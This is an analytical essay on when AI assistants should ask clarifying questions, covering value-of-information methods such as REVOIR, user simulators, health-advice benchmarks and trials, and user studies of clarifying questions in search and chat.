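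*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method meant to calculate the value of information for requests in ordinary language. The method builds on the theory of assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In an assistance game, the user and the assistant both try to get the user what the user wants, but only the user knows what that is. The assistant gets no reward just for learning what the user wants. A question helps only if it leads to a better action, and the user's effort in reading and answering it counts against both players.

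In the researchers' question-answering test, REVOIR works as follows.

1. A language model proposes five guesses at what the user means. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and grades it against each guess. The average grade, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question, it imagines a user with each of the five intents and writes that user's reply.
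4. After each imagined reply, the model revises its guesses, drafts a new answer and grades it. The average of these grades, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
5. If asking has the higher value, REVOIR asks the best of the five questions. Otherwise it gives the answer. After a real reply, it starts again.

This method runs while the assistant is working on a request and needs no special training, but it depends heavily on the guesses made in the first step. If someone asks what can replace chloride and none of the five guesses involves food, no imagined user will mention food, and the calculation will assign no value to a question that would have revealed that the request was about food.

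REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, a limitation its developers acknowledge. In Tang and colleagues' vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference on its own, but it changes the best plan once the agent has the other hidden facts. When two facts matter only in combination, a method that looks one question ahead could assign no value to asking about either one, and so ask about neither.

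The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible intents and an answer for each intent. One language model played the user and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The researchers compared REVOIR with several alternatives, including ReAct and a version of REVOIR that pursued information gain instead. ReAct is a common way of running AI agents in which the model reasons in words before each step and decides for itself whether to ask.

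The answers differed little in quality. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, against 0.540 for the information-gain version, 0.541 for ReAct and 0.495 for answering immediately. The information-gain version asked as many as nine questions without doing any better. Running ReAct 20 times and choosing among the results scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but needed more than three times as much computation. With GPT-5.4 mini, the information-gain version came close to REVOIR's score but asked more questions. REVOIR's main advantage is therefore that it stops asking questions when more are unlikely to improve the answer.

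Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results complicate the case for asking, because it did better when it reasoned and then answered without asking anything than with any of the methods that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors in the 1947, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this a shotgun approach and note that their grading did not penalise length. But a list that pairs each actor with a version is a conditional answer, and a film fan could read it faster than they could answer a question about which version they meant.

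In the second test, ADAPT, a simulated household robot makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences the robot satisfies.

| Method, with Llama 3.1 70B | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 43–44% | about 10 |
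| Always ask | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Told every preference in advance | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points and asked about a fifth as many questions. Its top figure of 59% slightly overstates its performance, because the example profiles in that case included the person the robot was serving. For people not among the examples, REVOIR reached 56% and the fine-tuned policy reached 43%.

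Using value of information rather than another rule may not explain all of these results, because how an assistant represents its guesses can matter as much as the rule it applies to them. The results are for REVOIR's best version, which tracked each preference separately. Another version guessed at complete sets of preferences and, without examples, satisfied only 33–35% of preferences, no better than ReAct at 36–37%.

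The researchers also tested whether more reasoning would lead an ordinary agent to ask at the right times. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models put the extra effort into composing a better answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request. The evidence comes from small models and one set of trivia-like questions, but it is a reason to doubt that models will get better at asking just by thinking for longer.

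### Answering first and being corrected

In real chats, a user can correct a wrong answer, and a reply like "no, I meant the 1994 film" is as informative as the answer to a clarifying question. Most research on clarifying questions leaves this out because it treats the assistant's answer as the end of the conversation. In a second version of the CondAmbigQA test, where the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR added the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now.

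Answering first often takes less effort from users because only those who get a wrong answer have to reply. Suppose an assistant's first guess is right for seven users out of ten. If it answers first, three users have to correct it, whereas all ten would have to answer a question if it asked first. With Llama 3.1 8B and its most generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, while the quality of its answers stayed about the same. None of the other methods cut back in this way.

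This works for film trivia because users can usually tell that they have the wrong film. The man in the bromism case couldn't tell that he had the wrong salt, and the correction eventually came from a hospital laboratory. If users don't notice that an answer is dangerous, the chance to correct it doesn't help, and the bare list in the salt example still costs 2.

REVOIR has no way to represent this. It estimates the chance that the user will correct it as one minus the probability of its most likely guess, so the estimate rises as that guess becomes less likely to be right. That is reasonable when users can judge the answer for themselves, but people often ask about health because they can't.

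A user may notice a mistake too late to fix it, because an agent can't always undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. In a long task, an agent may also build hours of work on an early misunderstanding. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) therefore treats the decision to interrupt such a task as a value-of-information problem in which timing should matter.

Answering first is therefore a good policy when the user will notice an error before it does lasting harm. Errors are easier to notice when the assistant states its assumption about what the request is for, even for a cook who knows nothing about bromide.

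### Simulated users and self-marked answers

Most of these results come from experiments that replace real users with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and answers the assistant's questions. The researchers tell it what the user really wants and how forthcoming to be. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which presents another method based on information gain, gives typical instructions. The simulator must answer only the one thing asked, in fewer than 20 words, and push back on vague questions. If the assistant asks "Can you provide more details?", the simulator should reply "What specifically do you need?"

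Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulator reveals everything in response to any question, a model in training will learn that vague questions are good enough. Strict simulators are meant to prevent this, but they are unrealistic too. The users they simulate know exactly what they want, can put it into words and have no reason to hide it, whereas Taylor's library readers often couldn't define what they were looking for.

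Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with people by having 19 participants play the person with the hidden facts in 79 sessions and running an ordinary simulator on the same tasks. The biggest difference came after the agent proposed a wrong plan. People rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the correct fact in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% of the simulator's. The participants were playing a role, with the facts in front of them, so users with their own problems might behave differently. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on later correction, because an assistant can do much less with "That's wrong" than with "I meant the 1994 film", which is the kind of reply REVOIR's simulated users were instructed to give.

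Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their user simulator against nine people, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The simulator agreed with the people on 72 of 89 conversations, but it had accepted 7 of the 15 answers they found unsatisfactory. A real user would have wanted those 7 corrected. REVOIR still performed well when the researchers made the simulator inattentive, so that a fifth of its replies were remarks like "Just go with your best guess."

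The grades deserve as much caution as the replies. In the same study, the grading model agreed with people in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers. That is better than chance, but it may not be enough to separate the leading methods in the CondAmbigQA test, which often scored only one or two hundredths of a point apart.

In REVOIR, one model guesses the intent, simulates the replies, writes the answers and grades them. If the model lacks the information that bromide is poisonous, it will grade bromide as a good substitute for table salt for both the cook and the chemist, and will have no reason to ask which one the user is. The same error would then cause a bad answer and hide the need for a question.

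The scale of the grades is also a problem. Grades in the question-answering test run from 0 to 1, so an answer that poisons the user can score no worse than one about the wrong film. That test has no penalty for short messages, and ADAPT deducted 0.0005 per question on the same scale. REVOIR could in principle use other figures, and a harm of 1,000 for poisoning the user would make it far more likely to ask about food. But somebody would have to supply that figure, and the model would have to identify which answers it applied to.

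## What goes wrong when health advice is given without context

The salt example had to use an invented figure for harm. Researchers have come closest to measuring actual harm by testing how well assistants give health advice when they know too little about the user. Their results mix three kinds of failure, and a clarifying question can prevent only two of them.

Factual error is the one failure that asking what a request is for can't prevent. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) summarises a study that asked five chatbots clear, evidence-based questions and found half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. A model that has learned something false about a medicine will probably repeat it, however much information it has about the user.

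An assistant can also give facts that are correct but don't apply to the user's purpose. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical processes, and the man with bromism may have read that and applied it to his diet. An assistant could catch this kind of mistake by asking what the information is for.

The assistant can also give advice that would be right for someone else. Resting in a dark room is sensible for someone with a migraine, but someone with a similar headache from a bleed around the brain needs an ambulance. Both want to know what to do about a headache, so asking about their purpose wouldn't help, and the assistant has to ask about the headache instead.

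### How HealthBench scores a question

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health conversations. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The users in the conversations include patients and clinicians.

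The model under test writes a single reply, to the last message in the conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that particular conversation. The median conversation has 11 of them, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe mistakes. The score is

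points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available,

and a result below zero counts as zero.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse fast and that the patient's oxygen is still dropping. A reply earns 5 points for an early and clear emergency referral and another 5 if it "is relevant and does not seek unnecessary context". The graded reply met only the second criterion, so it scored 5 out of 10. HealthBench can therefore reward a model for not asking, which makes sense in an emergency like this one.

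OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. In the context-seeking theme, the user has left out important details, and the model is tested on whether it notices and asks for them. But its score on this theme can also depend on accuracy, completeness and clear writing, because the same conversations can include criteria for those. OpenAI groups the criteria separately from the themes. The group called context awareness covers both asking for missing details and using information the model already has, such as which country the user is in.

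In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. A question would be useless, and the criteria instead give the model 5 points for a suitably hedged or conditional answer.

The main weakness of this design is that the conversation stops after one reply. A good question earns points even if a real user would not have answered it or the model would not have used the answer well. The test can also favour long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now corrects for this in *GPT-5.6* (2026), where a HealthBench reply loses about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and replies under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

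### What the scores show about asking

In 2025, OpenAI reported overall HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with thinking. Context awareness was a weak point for at least some models at the time. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.23 overall but only about 0.16 for context awareness. Ravichandran and colleagues, who reported the second figure, work for a company that sells a competing medical assistant, but they read it off an OpenAI chart.

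By August 2026, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT scored 55.0, up from 49.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant. These scores are corrected for length and the 2025 scores aren't, so the two sets aren't comparable. OpenAI's August figures also aren't broken down by theme.

More recent and detailed results come from HealthBench Professional, a test with 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. *InclusionMed* (2026), a November comparison of 22 models, sorted the test's criteria into eight groups and looked at the top ten models in its overall ranking. Seven of the ten did worst on information gathering and clarification. The median pass rate for that group, weighted by the points each criterion is worth, was 66.1%, compared with 72.4% for medical accuracy. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate for information gathering and clarification, at 74.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest,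 at 55.2%.

The models scored highest, with a median of 79.7%, on adapting to the context and resources the clinician had described. They are evidently better at using context than at detecting when it is missing. But these users were clinicians, who know what another clinician would need to hear, and patients probably leave out more.

*InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench because the scores of the eight models it tried were too close together to rank them usefully.

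Part of the weakness may come from how models are instructed. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and otherwise give guidance and state its assumptions. All four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with the prompt than without it. The prompt also tells the model to check the request for mistaken premises, so the gain can't all be credited to asking questions.

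However, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions. Those models were older, which may fully explain the result, but the tests may also reward different things. HealthBench Professional grades one reply, whereas in a longer conversation a model also has to ask the right question and then use the answer.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared its models' replies to health conversations with replies written by physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians judged both sets of replies. The physicians failed to ask for needed context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. This is some evidence against the presumption of the doctors in the bromism case that a medical professional would have asked. However, OpenAI ran the comparison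 itself, and physicians writing a single reply to a stranger may ask less than they would in a clinic.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, answer without a conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded them on HealthBench questions using only the criteria for accuracy and completeness, so they lost no points for failing to ask for context. On 495 questions from the context-seeking theme, in which the user has left something out, they still earned only 35.2% of the available points. These overviews more often lacked something a physician wanted to see than contained something false. Of the 335 that could lose points for inaccurate or harmful content, 14.3% did, compared with 27.5% for questions about uncertain matters.

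### The Oxford trial

HealthBench's conversations are fixed in advance, so it can't show what people do with a chatbot. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from the University of Oxford that did. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the make-up of the UK's adult population and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

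The scenarios covered ten medical conditions. Some participants discussed their scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine. Everyone then said what the condition might be and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

*Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that when researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the chatbots identified a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and the right next step in no more than 44.2%. The control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and did no worse than the chatbot users at choosing what to do.

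About half of the mistakes in a study of AI chatbots' health advice seemed to happen because users left out relevant facts, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't give details of how bad the pain was, where it was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion.

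The headache scenario shows how small the missing fact can be. Two participants told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One added that it had come on suddenly and was the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. The other called it "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark, quiet room. The scenario described a bleed around the brain, so following that advice could have been fatal. Asking whether the headache came on suddenly would probably have changed the advice, and the participant could have found the answer in the scenario.

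Bean thinks that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, instead of relying on users to describe everything. The trial can't show how much this would have helped, because it compared existing chatbots and had no group in which the chatbot was made to ask more. The estimate that users' omissions caused half of the mistakes comes from reading the conversations afterwards.

Asking would leave two other problems unsolved. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by one of the researchers, a GP, says that chatbots often mentioned the right condition at some point, but the user had dropped or forgotten it by the end. The chatbots also chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time, even when given every fact in the scenario. If perfect questioning had brought users up to the chatbots' level, they would have gained about 12 percentage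 points on choosing the next step, the decision that matters most for their safety, and about 60 points on naming the condition.

The trial has limits. The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and people in real pain may describe it differently. They can say where it hurts without looking it up, but they may also be frightened or not know that the speed of onset matters. The models tested also date from 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the version in the trial did, but such questions could still be rare if the older version hardly ever asked them.

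The chatbots also did far better when another chatbot played the patient than when a person did. This is another reason to be cautious about the results in the previous section that relied on user simulators.

### When the user's background changes the answer

Advice may still be unsafe after a user describes their symptoms, because the same words can affect people differently. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sympathetic reply that comforts one user but pushes another, who is already suicidal, towards killing themselves. The paper's test, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, including health, money and relationships. Some scenarios come from Reddit posts and the rest were generated.

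In one scenario, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. The model gets either the question alone or the question with a profile of the user, such as that they are 23 and anxious. The profiles draw on ten facts, including the user's job, finances, physical and mental health, and any history of self-harm. The replies get scores out of 5 for empathy, sensitivity to risk and how well they fit the user's situation.

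Across six models, the average mark rose from 2.8 without the profile to 4.0 with it, which Wu and colleagues report as a 43.2% improvement in safety. Calling this "safety" is generous, because a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly fit its reply to the user's situation, and will tend to lose marks for that even if its advice is harmless. The researchers also used GPT-4o as an evaluator, and nobody acted on the replies. The result does show that the models could use the background when they had it, which is necessary for a question to be worth asking.

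Asking for all ten facts before every answer would be absurd, so the researchers built an agent called RAISE that asks for only a few. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone uses it, RAISE takes a set of sample requests and searches for the order of questions that improves the reply most within a limited number of questions. It stores the best order for each request.
2. When a user sends a new request, RAISE finds a stored order and asks for the facts in that order. A separate part of the agent decides when it knows enough to answer safely.

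RAISE asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised the marks by up to 31.6%, nearly three-quarters of the improvement gained by giving the full profile. Searching for the best order of questions improved the marks by only 5.9% over simpler ways of choosing what to ask, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from asking a few sensible questions.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might fill in the user's profile without asking. Knowing the user's background can help it avoid giving advice that doesn't suit them, but can also make it too confident about what a request is for. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares agents with and without memories of the user on the same harmful requests. In one example, an agent that remembered the user went hiking mistook a malicious request for an innocent question about campfires and gave detailed instructions, while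 an agent without the memory refused. The harmless memory of hiking had no bearing on what the user wanted this time.

### When the model takes the history

Doctors usually have to gather the facts of a case by taking a history, in which they choose each question in light of the patient's last answer. *MediQ* (2024) was an early test of whether language models could do this. One model plays a patient and another plays a medical expert, who starts with only part of the information. At each turn, the expert either asks the patient a question or, if it decides it knows enough, gives its final answer. GPT-4 and Llama-3, among the best models at the time, struggled to gather the information they needed.

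An expert can fail this test by stopping too soon, asking poor questions or drawing the wrong conclusion from the replies. *MediQ* reports better results from a version that judged its own confidence better, which suggests that stopping too soon caused some of the failures. *ALFA* (2025) used the same set-up to study the questions separately. It kept the same model for deciding when to stop and for giving the answer, and changed only the model that wrote the questions.

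Google has since tried history-taking with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched on a shared screen, ready to step in. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

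AMIE, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, keeps a summary of the patient's story, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information throughout the chat, and bases its questions on them. Before giving its assessment, it summarizes the case for the patient and invites corrections. This summary works like a stated assumption about the purpose of a request, but it covers the facts of the illness.

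A hundred patients finished the chat, and the researchers analysed the 98 who went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list, which the researchers cut off at seven, for 88 of the 98 patients, in the top three for 73 and at the top for 55. In more than half of the cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the comparison relied partly on the physicians' judgement.

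The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatting with AMIE led to better care than an ordinary appointment would have. Eight physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without being told which were which. They found the diagnoses about equally good and the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. But the clinicians had received AMIE's transcript before the visit, so AMIE's questions may have helped them reach their diagnoses. They could also examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't.

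AMIE's 90% and the 34.5% in the Oxford trial measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that asking closes the gap. The Boston researchers graded the list of diagnoses that AMIE produced, while Bean and colleagues graded what people believed after talking to a chatbot. A patient in Boston could have had the right diagnosis on the list and come away thinking they had something else.

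The patients were also a selected group. They had to speak English as their main language and use a computer instead of a phone, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, but two such patients reached the chat before anyone noticed. Like Taylor's library users, both had something else in mind when they described their problem at the front desk, so the reason for the visit in the clinic's records didn't match what they wanted to discuss.

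### From cases to rates

A single case like the bromism one can't show how often people come to harm after consulting a chatbot. Even a large collection of case reports would be a skewed sample. Doctors write up what surprises them, which makes rare events look common, but they miss cases where the patient never mentions the chatbot. The man with bromism didn't mention it until he was recovering.

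Even a very low rate of harm could matter. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a million of them came to harm, that would be about 230 people a week, and a doctor could easily work for decades without knowingly meeting one of them.

Test scores don't provide the missing rate either. OpenAI chose HealthBench's conversations partly for their difficulty, and PENGUIN covers only sensitive subjects. OpenAI warns in its August 2026 report that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent ordinary use. The Oxford trial gives a rate, but only for ten conditions that the researchers chose.

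The Boston study comes closer because it followed real patients. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they added a clarification or correction three times, once because AMIE thought the date of a past operation was in the future. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a stop.

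OpenAI monitors its own traffic and reports that the share of health replies with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months in 2026, but it doesn't give the starting share. This kind of monitoring is also designed to catch factual errors, which asking what a request is for can't prevent. A reply that names bromide as a substitute for chloride would probably pass, since it is true. To find out how often true replies are put to the wrong use or reach the wrong person, someone would have to ask a random sample of users what they wanted the answer for and what they did with it.

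## What questions cost users, and replies that avoid the cost

The salt example included only the effort of reading a question and typing a reply, but questions can burden users in other ways. Users wait longer for the answer, and some give up before it comes. They may have to reveal something private, such as an illness or a pregnancy, that they had left out on purpose. Librarians know that a question about purpose can also sound like an accusation. Some users can't answer because they haven't decided what they want.

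How much a question disrupts a user depends on what they are doing when it arrives. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when the work concerned architecture or security. A coding agent that stops after an hour to ask a question that takes ten seconds to answer could set its user back 15 minutes, if the user has moved on to other work. Someone who has just typed a question into a chat window is still looking at the screen, so an immediate question disrupts them much less.

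### Lessons from web search

Some of the largest studies of how people react to clarifying questions come from search engines. By 2020, Microsoft's Bing was showing a question above the results of some searches, with up to five clickable answers. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) examined more than 74 million instances of Bing showing these questions in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*.

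People clicked on "What are you trying to do?", which asks about purpose, as much as 500% more than on "Which … do you mean?", which asks about meaning. Bing chose its question to suit the search, so the two questions went to people looking for different things, and the wording may explain only part of the gap. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers sorted the searches by type. Questions got about twice as many clicks when the search was on a topic with several sides as when it contained an ambiguous word. Zamani and colleagues suggest that this is because one meaning of an ambiguous word is often much more common than the rest, and the top results already cover it.

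When people used Bing's questions, they showed signs of dissatisfaction, such as quickly rephrasing the search, 16.6% less often than Bing's users overall. The researchers warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because Bing asked no question for many searches. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that searchers could also ignore the question and go straight to the results below it. An assistant that asks before it answers gives the user no results to skip to, so Bing's clicks are better evidence of which questions people like than of how long they will wait for an answer.

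*Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the effects of poor questions. The researchers gave 89 people search tasks, such as collecting information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. Some used a plain search engine, while others also saw questions the researchers had written. One good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A poor one asked what the person would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

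| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Positive ratings for helpfulness | Time per task | Correct results saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 67 seconds | 1.9 |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 22% | 69 seconds | 2.2 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 50% | 56 seconds | 1.6 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 72% | 90 seconds | 3.0 |

People who were asked poor questions were less satisfied than people who were asked none, though they saved slightly more correct results. In this table, no difference from plain search in time or results was statistically significant, and satisfaction typically varied by about a point between people, so the figures are only a rough guide. The evidence against asking every time is a little stronger. People who got a question with every search, whatever its quality, spent more than 100 seconds on a task and found correct results more slowly than people who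 got none. A good question also didn't fully make up for an earlier poor one, as satisfaction was then 3.04, still below the figure for no questions.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) reports a separate user study in which middling questions also did harm, and concludes that it may be better to let people finish without a question than to ask one that isn't good. In both studies, asking a poor question was worse than asking none, but the results for middling questions differed.

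People will answer many questions if they can see the point of them. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), an online experiment on product search, users answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they found the product they wanted, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Participants in an experiment are probably more patient than ordinary users. More worryingly, 12–17% of the participants' answers contradicted the product's description, so an assistant that asks what a request is for and treats the reply as certain will sometimes rely on a wrong answer.

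### What happens when a chat assistant asks first

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how questions affected 180 people who used a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a dinner with friends. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each reply, and the rest got replies straight away. Each question offered two options and gave an advantage and a drawback of each. For example, people choosing a smart lock said whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it.

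Only 17% of the participants who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort. The group as a whole rated its satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Its members also felt that the assistant had understood them better, and they asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes afterwards.

But the researchers had planted mistakes in two of the three replies each person saw. One reply fit the user's wish to install the lock but recommended a model that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it working within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a reply, compared with 81 for the others. They were also more likely to accept a faulty reply if the mistake was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about (60%) than if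 it was elsewhere (43%).

Questions therefore lead users to check the answer less carefully, a harm they don't notice and wouldn't complain about. Someone who has just told an assistant that a salt substitute is for food has good reason to think the next reply will suggest something safe to eat. An assistant that asks about purpose has to answer more carefully, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that it should run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it asked about.

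The experiment probably makes asking look somewhat better than it is, because the replies in the group without questions followed preferences picked at random. A real assistant would guess better than that, or cover both options. The reading times also leave out the time people spent on the questions, so they don't show that asking saves time overall. The people who were asked questions also got replies that suited their tastes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions or the replies made them less careful.

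*Towards Better Health Conversations* describes four studies in which Google researchers watched people use chatbots for their own health problems. In one study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of an assistant. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked first. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor and inspired confidence because it asked for more information "before jumping right into an answer". This is the most direct comparison here of asking first with answering first, but the participants were in hour-long interviews with a researcher, so they had little reason to hurry.

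In the largest of the studies, 130 people tried both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one that Google had trained to ask questions. They found the version that asked questions more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would choose next time. That version also showed its best answer so far in a side panel while it asked, so nobody had to wait for one. The result is therefore good evidence for asking questions alongside an answer, but we can learn little from it about making people wait.

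Neither group of researchers could learn much about privacy or suspicion. The people in Google's studies had volunteered a health question they were willing to discuss, and the largest study excluded mental health. Zheng and colleagues' experiment was about earbuds, which people have little reason to keep private. The researchers also paid participants to finish, so the experiment can't show how many people would have closed the window when they saw a question instead of an answer.

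### "Less back and forth"

Companies that sell AI assistants have commercial reasons to keep them from asking questions. OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* for 5 March 2026 that GPT-5.4 delivers what the user asked for "with less back and forth". In January, the company had shortened an earlier model's default thinking time because it saw that users preferred faster responses.

A model can use fewer turns without asking fewer questions, for instance by getting things right the first time. GPT-5.4 can start by showing its plan, a kind of stated assumption, so that the user can correct it midway. OpenAI says ChatGPT now asks more follow-up questions about health than it used to. But a company that treats every extra turn as a failure will discourage useful questions along with useless ones.

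Extra turns often mean that something has gone wrong. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a small trial of self-reported chatbot use, participants judged 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts to be failures, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. This is most likely because people write again when the first answer is bad. But a good clarifying question also adds a turn, so we can't tell from the number of turns alone whether the assistant avoided a mistake or made one.

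Some of OpenAI's other changes in 2026 affect the alternatives to asking. One update cut unnecessary caveats, another cut endings such as "If you want…", and a third produced fewer replies that were too long or had too many bullet points. Each is a sensible response to an annoying habit. But a warning is a caveat, a conditional answer is often long and full of bullet points, and a final question can begin with "If you want". If training discourages useful caveats, long replies and closing questions along with the rest, the assistant will give only the bare answer.

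### Five ways to avoid asking first

A warning about the dangerous use works best when there is only one such use and the assistant can describe it in a sentence. The chemist can read it in a second, and it may save the cook from being poisoned. But readers are more likely to ignore warnings if every reply contains one. A warning that bromide is poisonous also doesn't tell the cook what to season food with instead.

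A conditional answer solves that problem by giving each user something to do. People seem to choose this form when the possibilities are few. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as tending bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. When participants didn't know whether the customer preferred cocktails or soft drinks, they became more likely to list everything if there were four drinks, but more likely to ask if there were eight.

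But people are not a perfect model for an assistant to copy, because they give the stakes much less weight than the value-of-information rule does. In a second experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they would be to act or to ask. Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only four or five points.

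A conditional answer gets longer with every purpose it covers, and people skim long answers. It may also leave out the user's real purpose. Even if it includes that purpose, the user has to recognise which part applies, so the conditions should describe things the user can observe. Someone at home can act on "if the headache came on suddenly, call an ambulance", but not on "if you have a bleed around the brain, call an ambulance".

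A stated assumption is shorter, and it suits requests where one purpose is much more common than the others. When Bing asked people which version of Windows they meant, "Windows 10" got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions, according to Zamani and colleagues. An assistant at that time could have started its answer with "For Windows 10", and people who wanted another version would have seen the mistake at once. The assumption has to come at the start, where people will read it before they act. It is a poor choice when the less common purpose is the dangerous one, because a few people with that purpose may miss the sentence.

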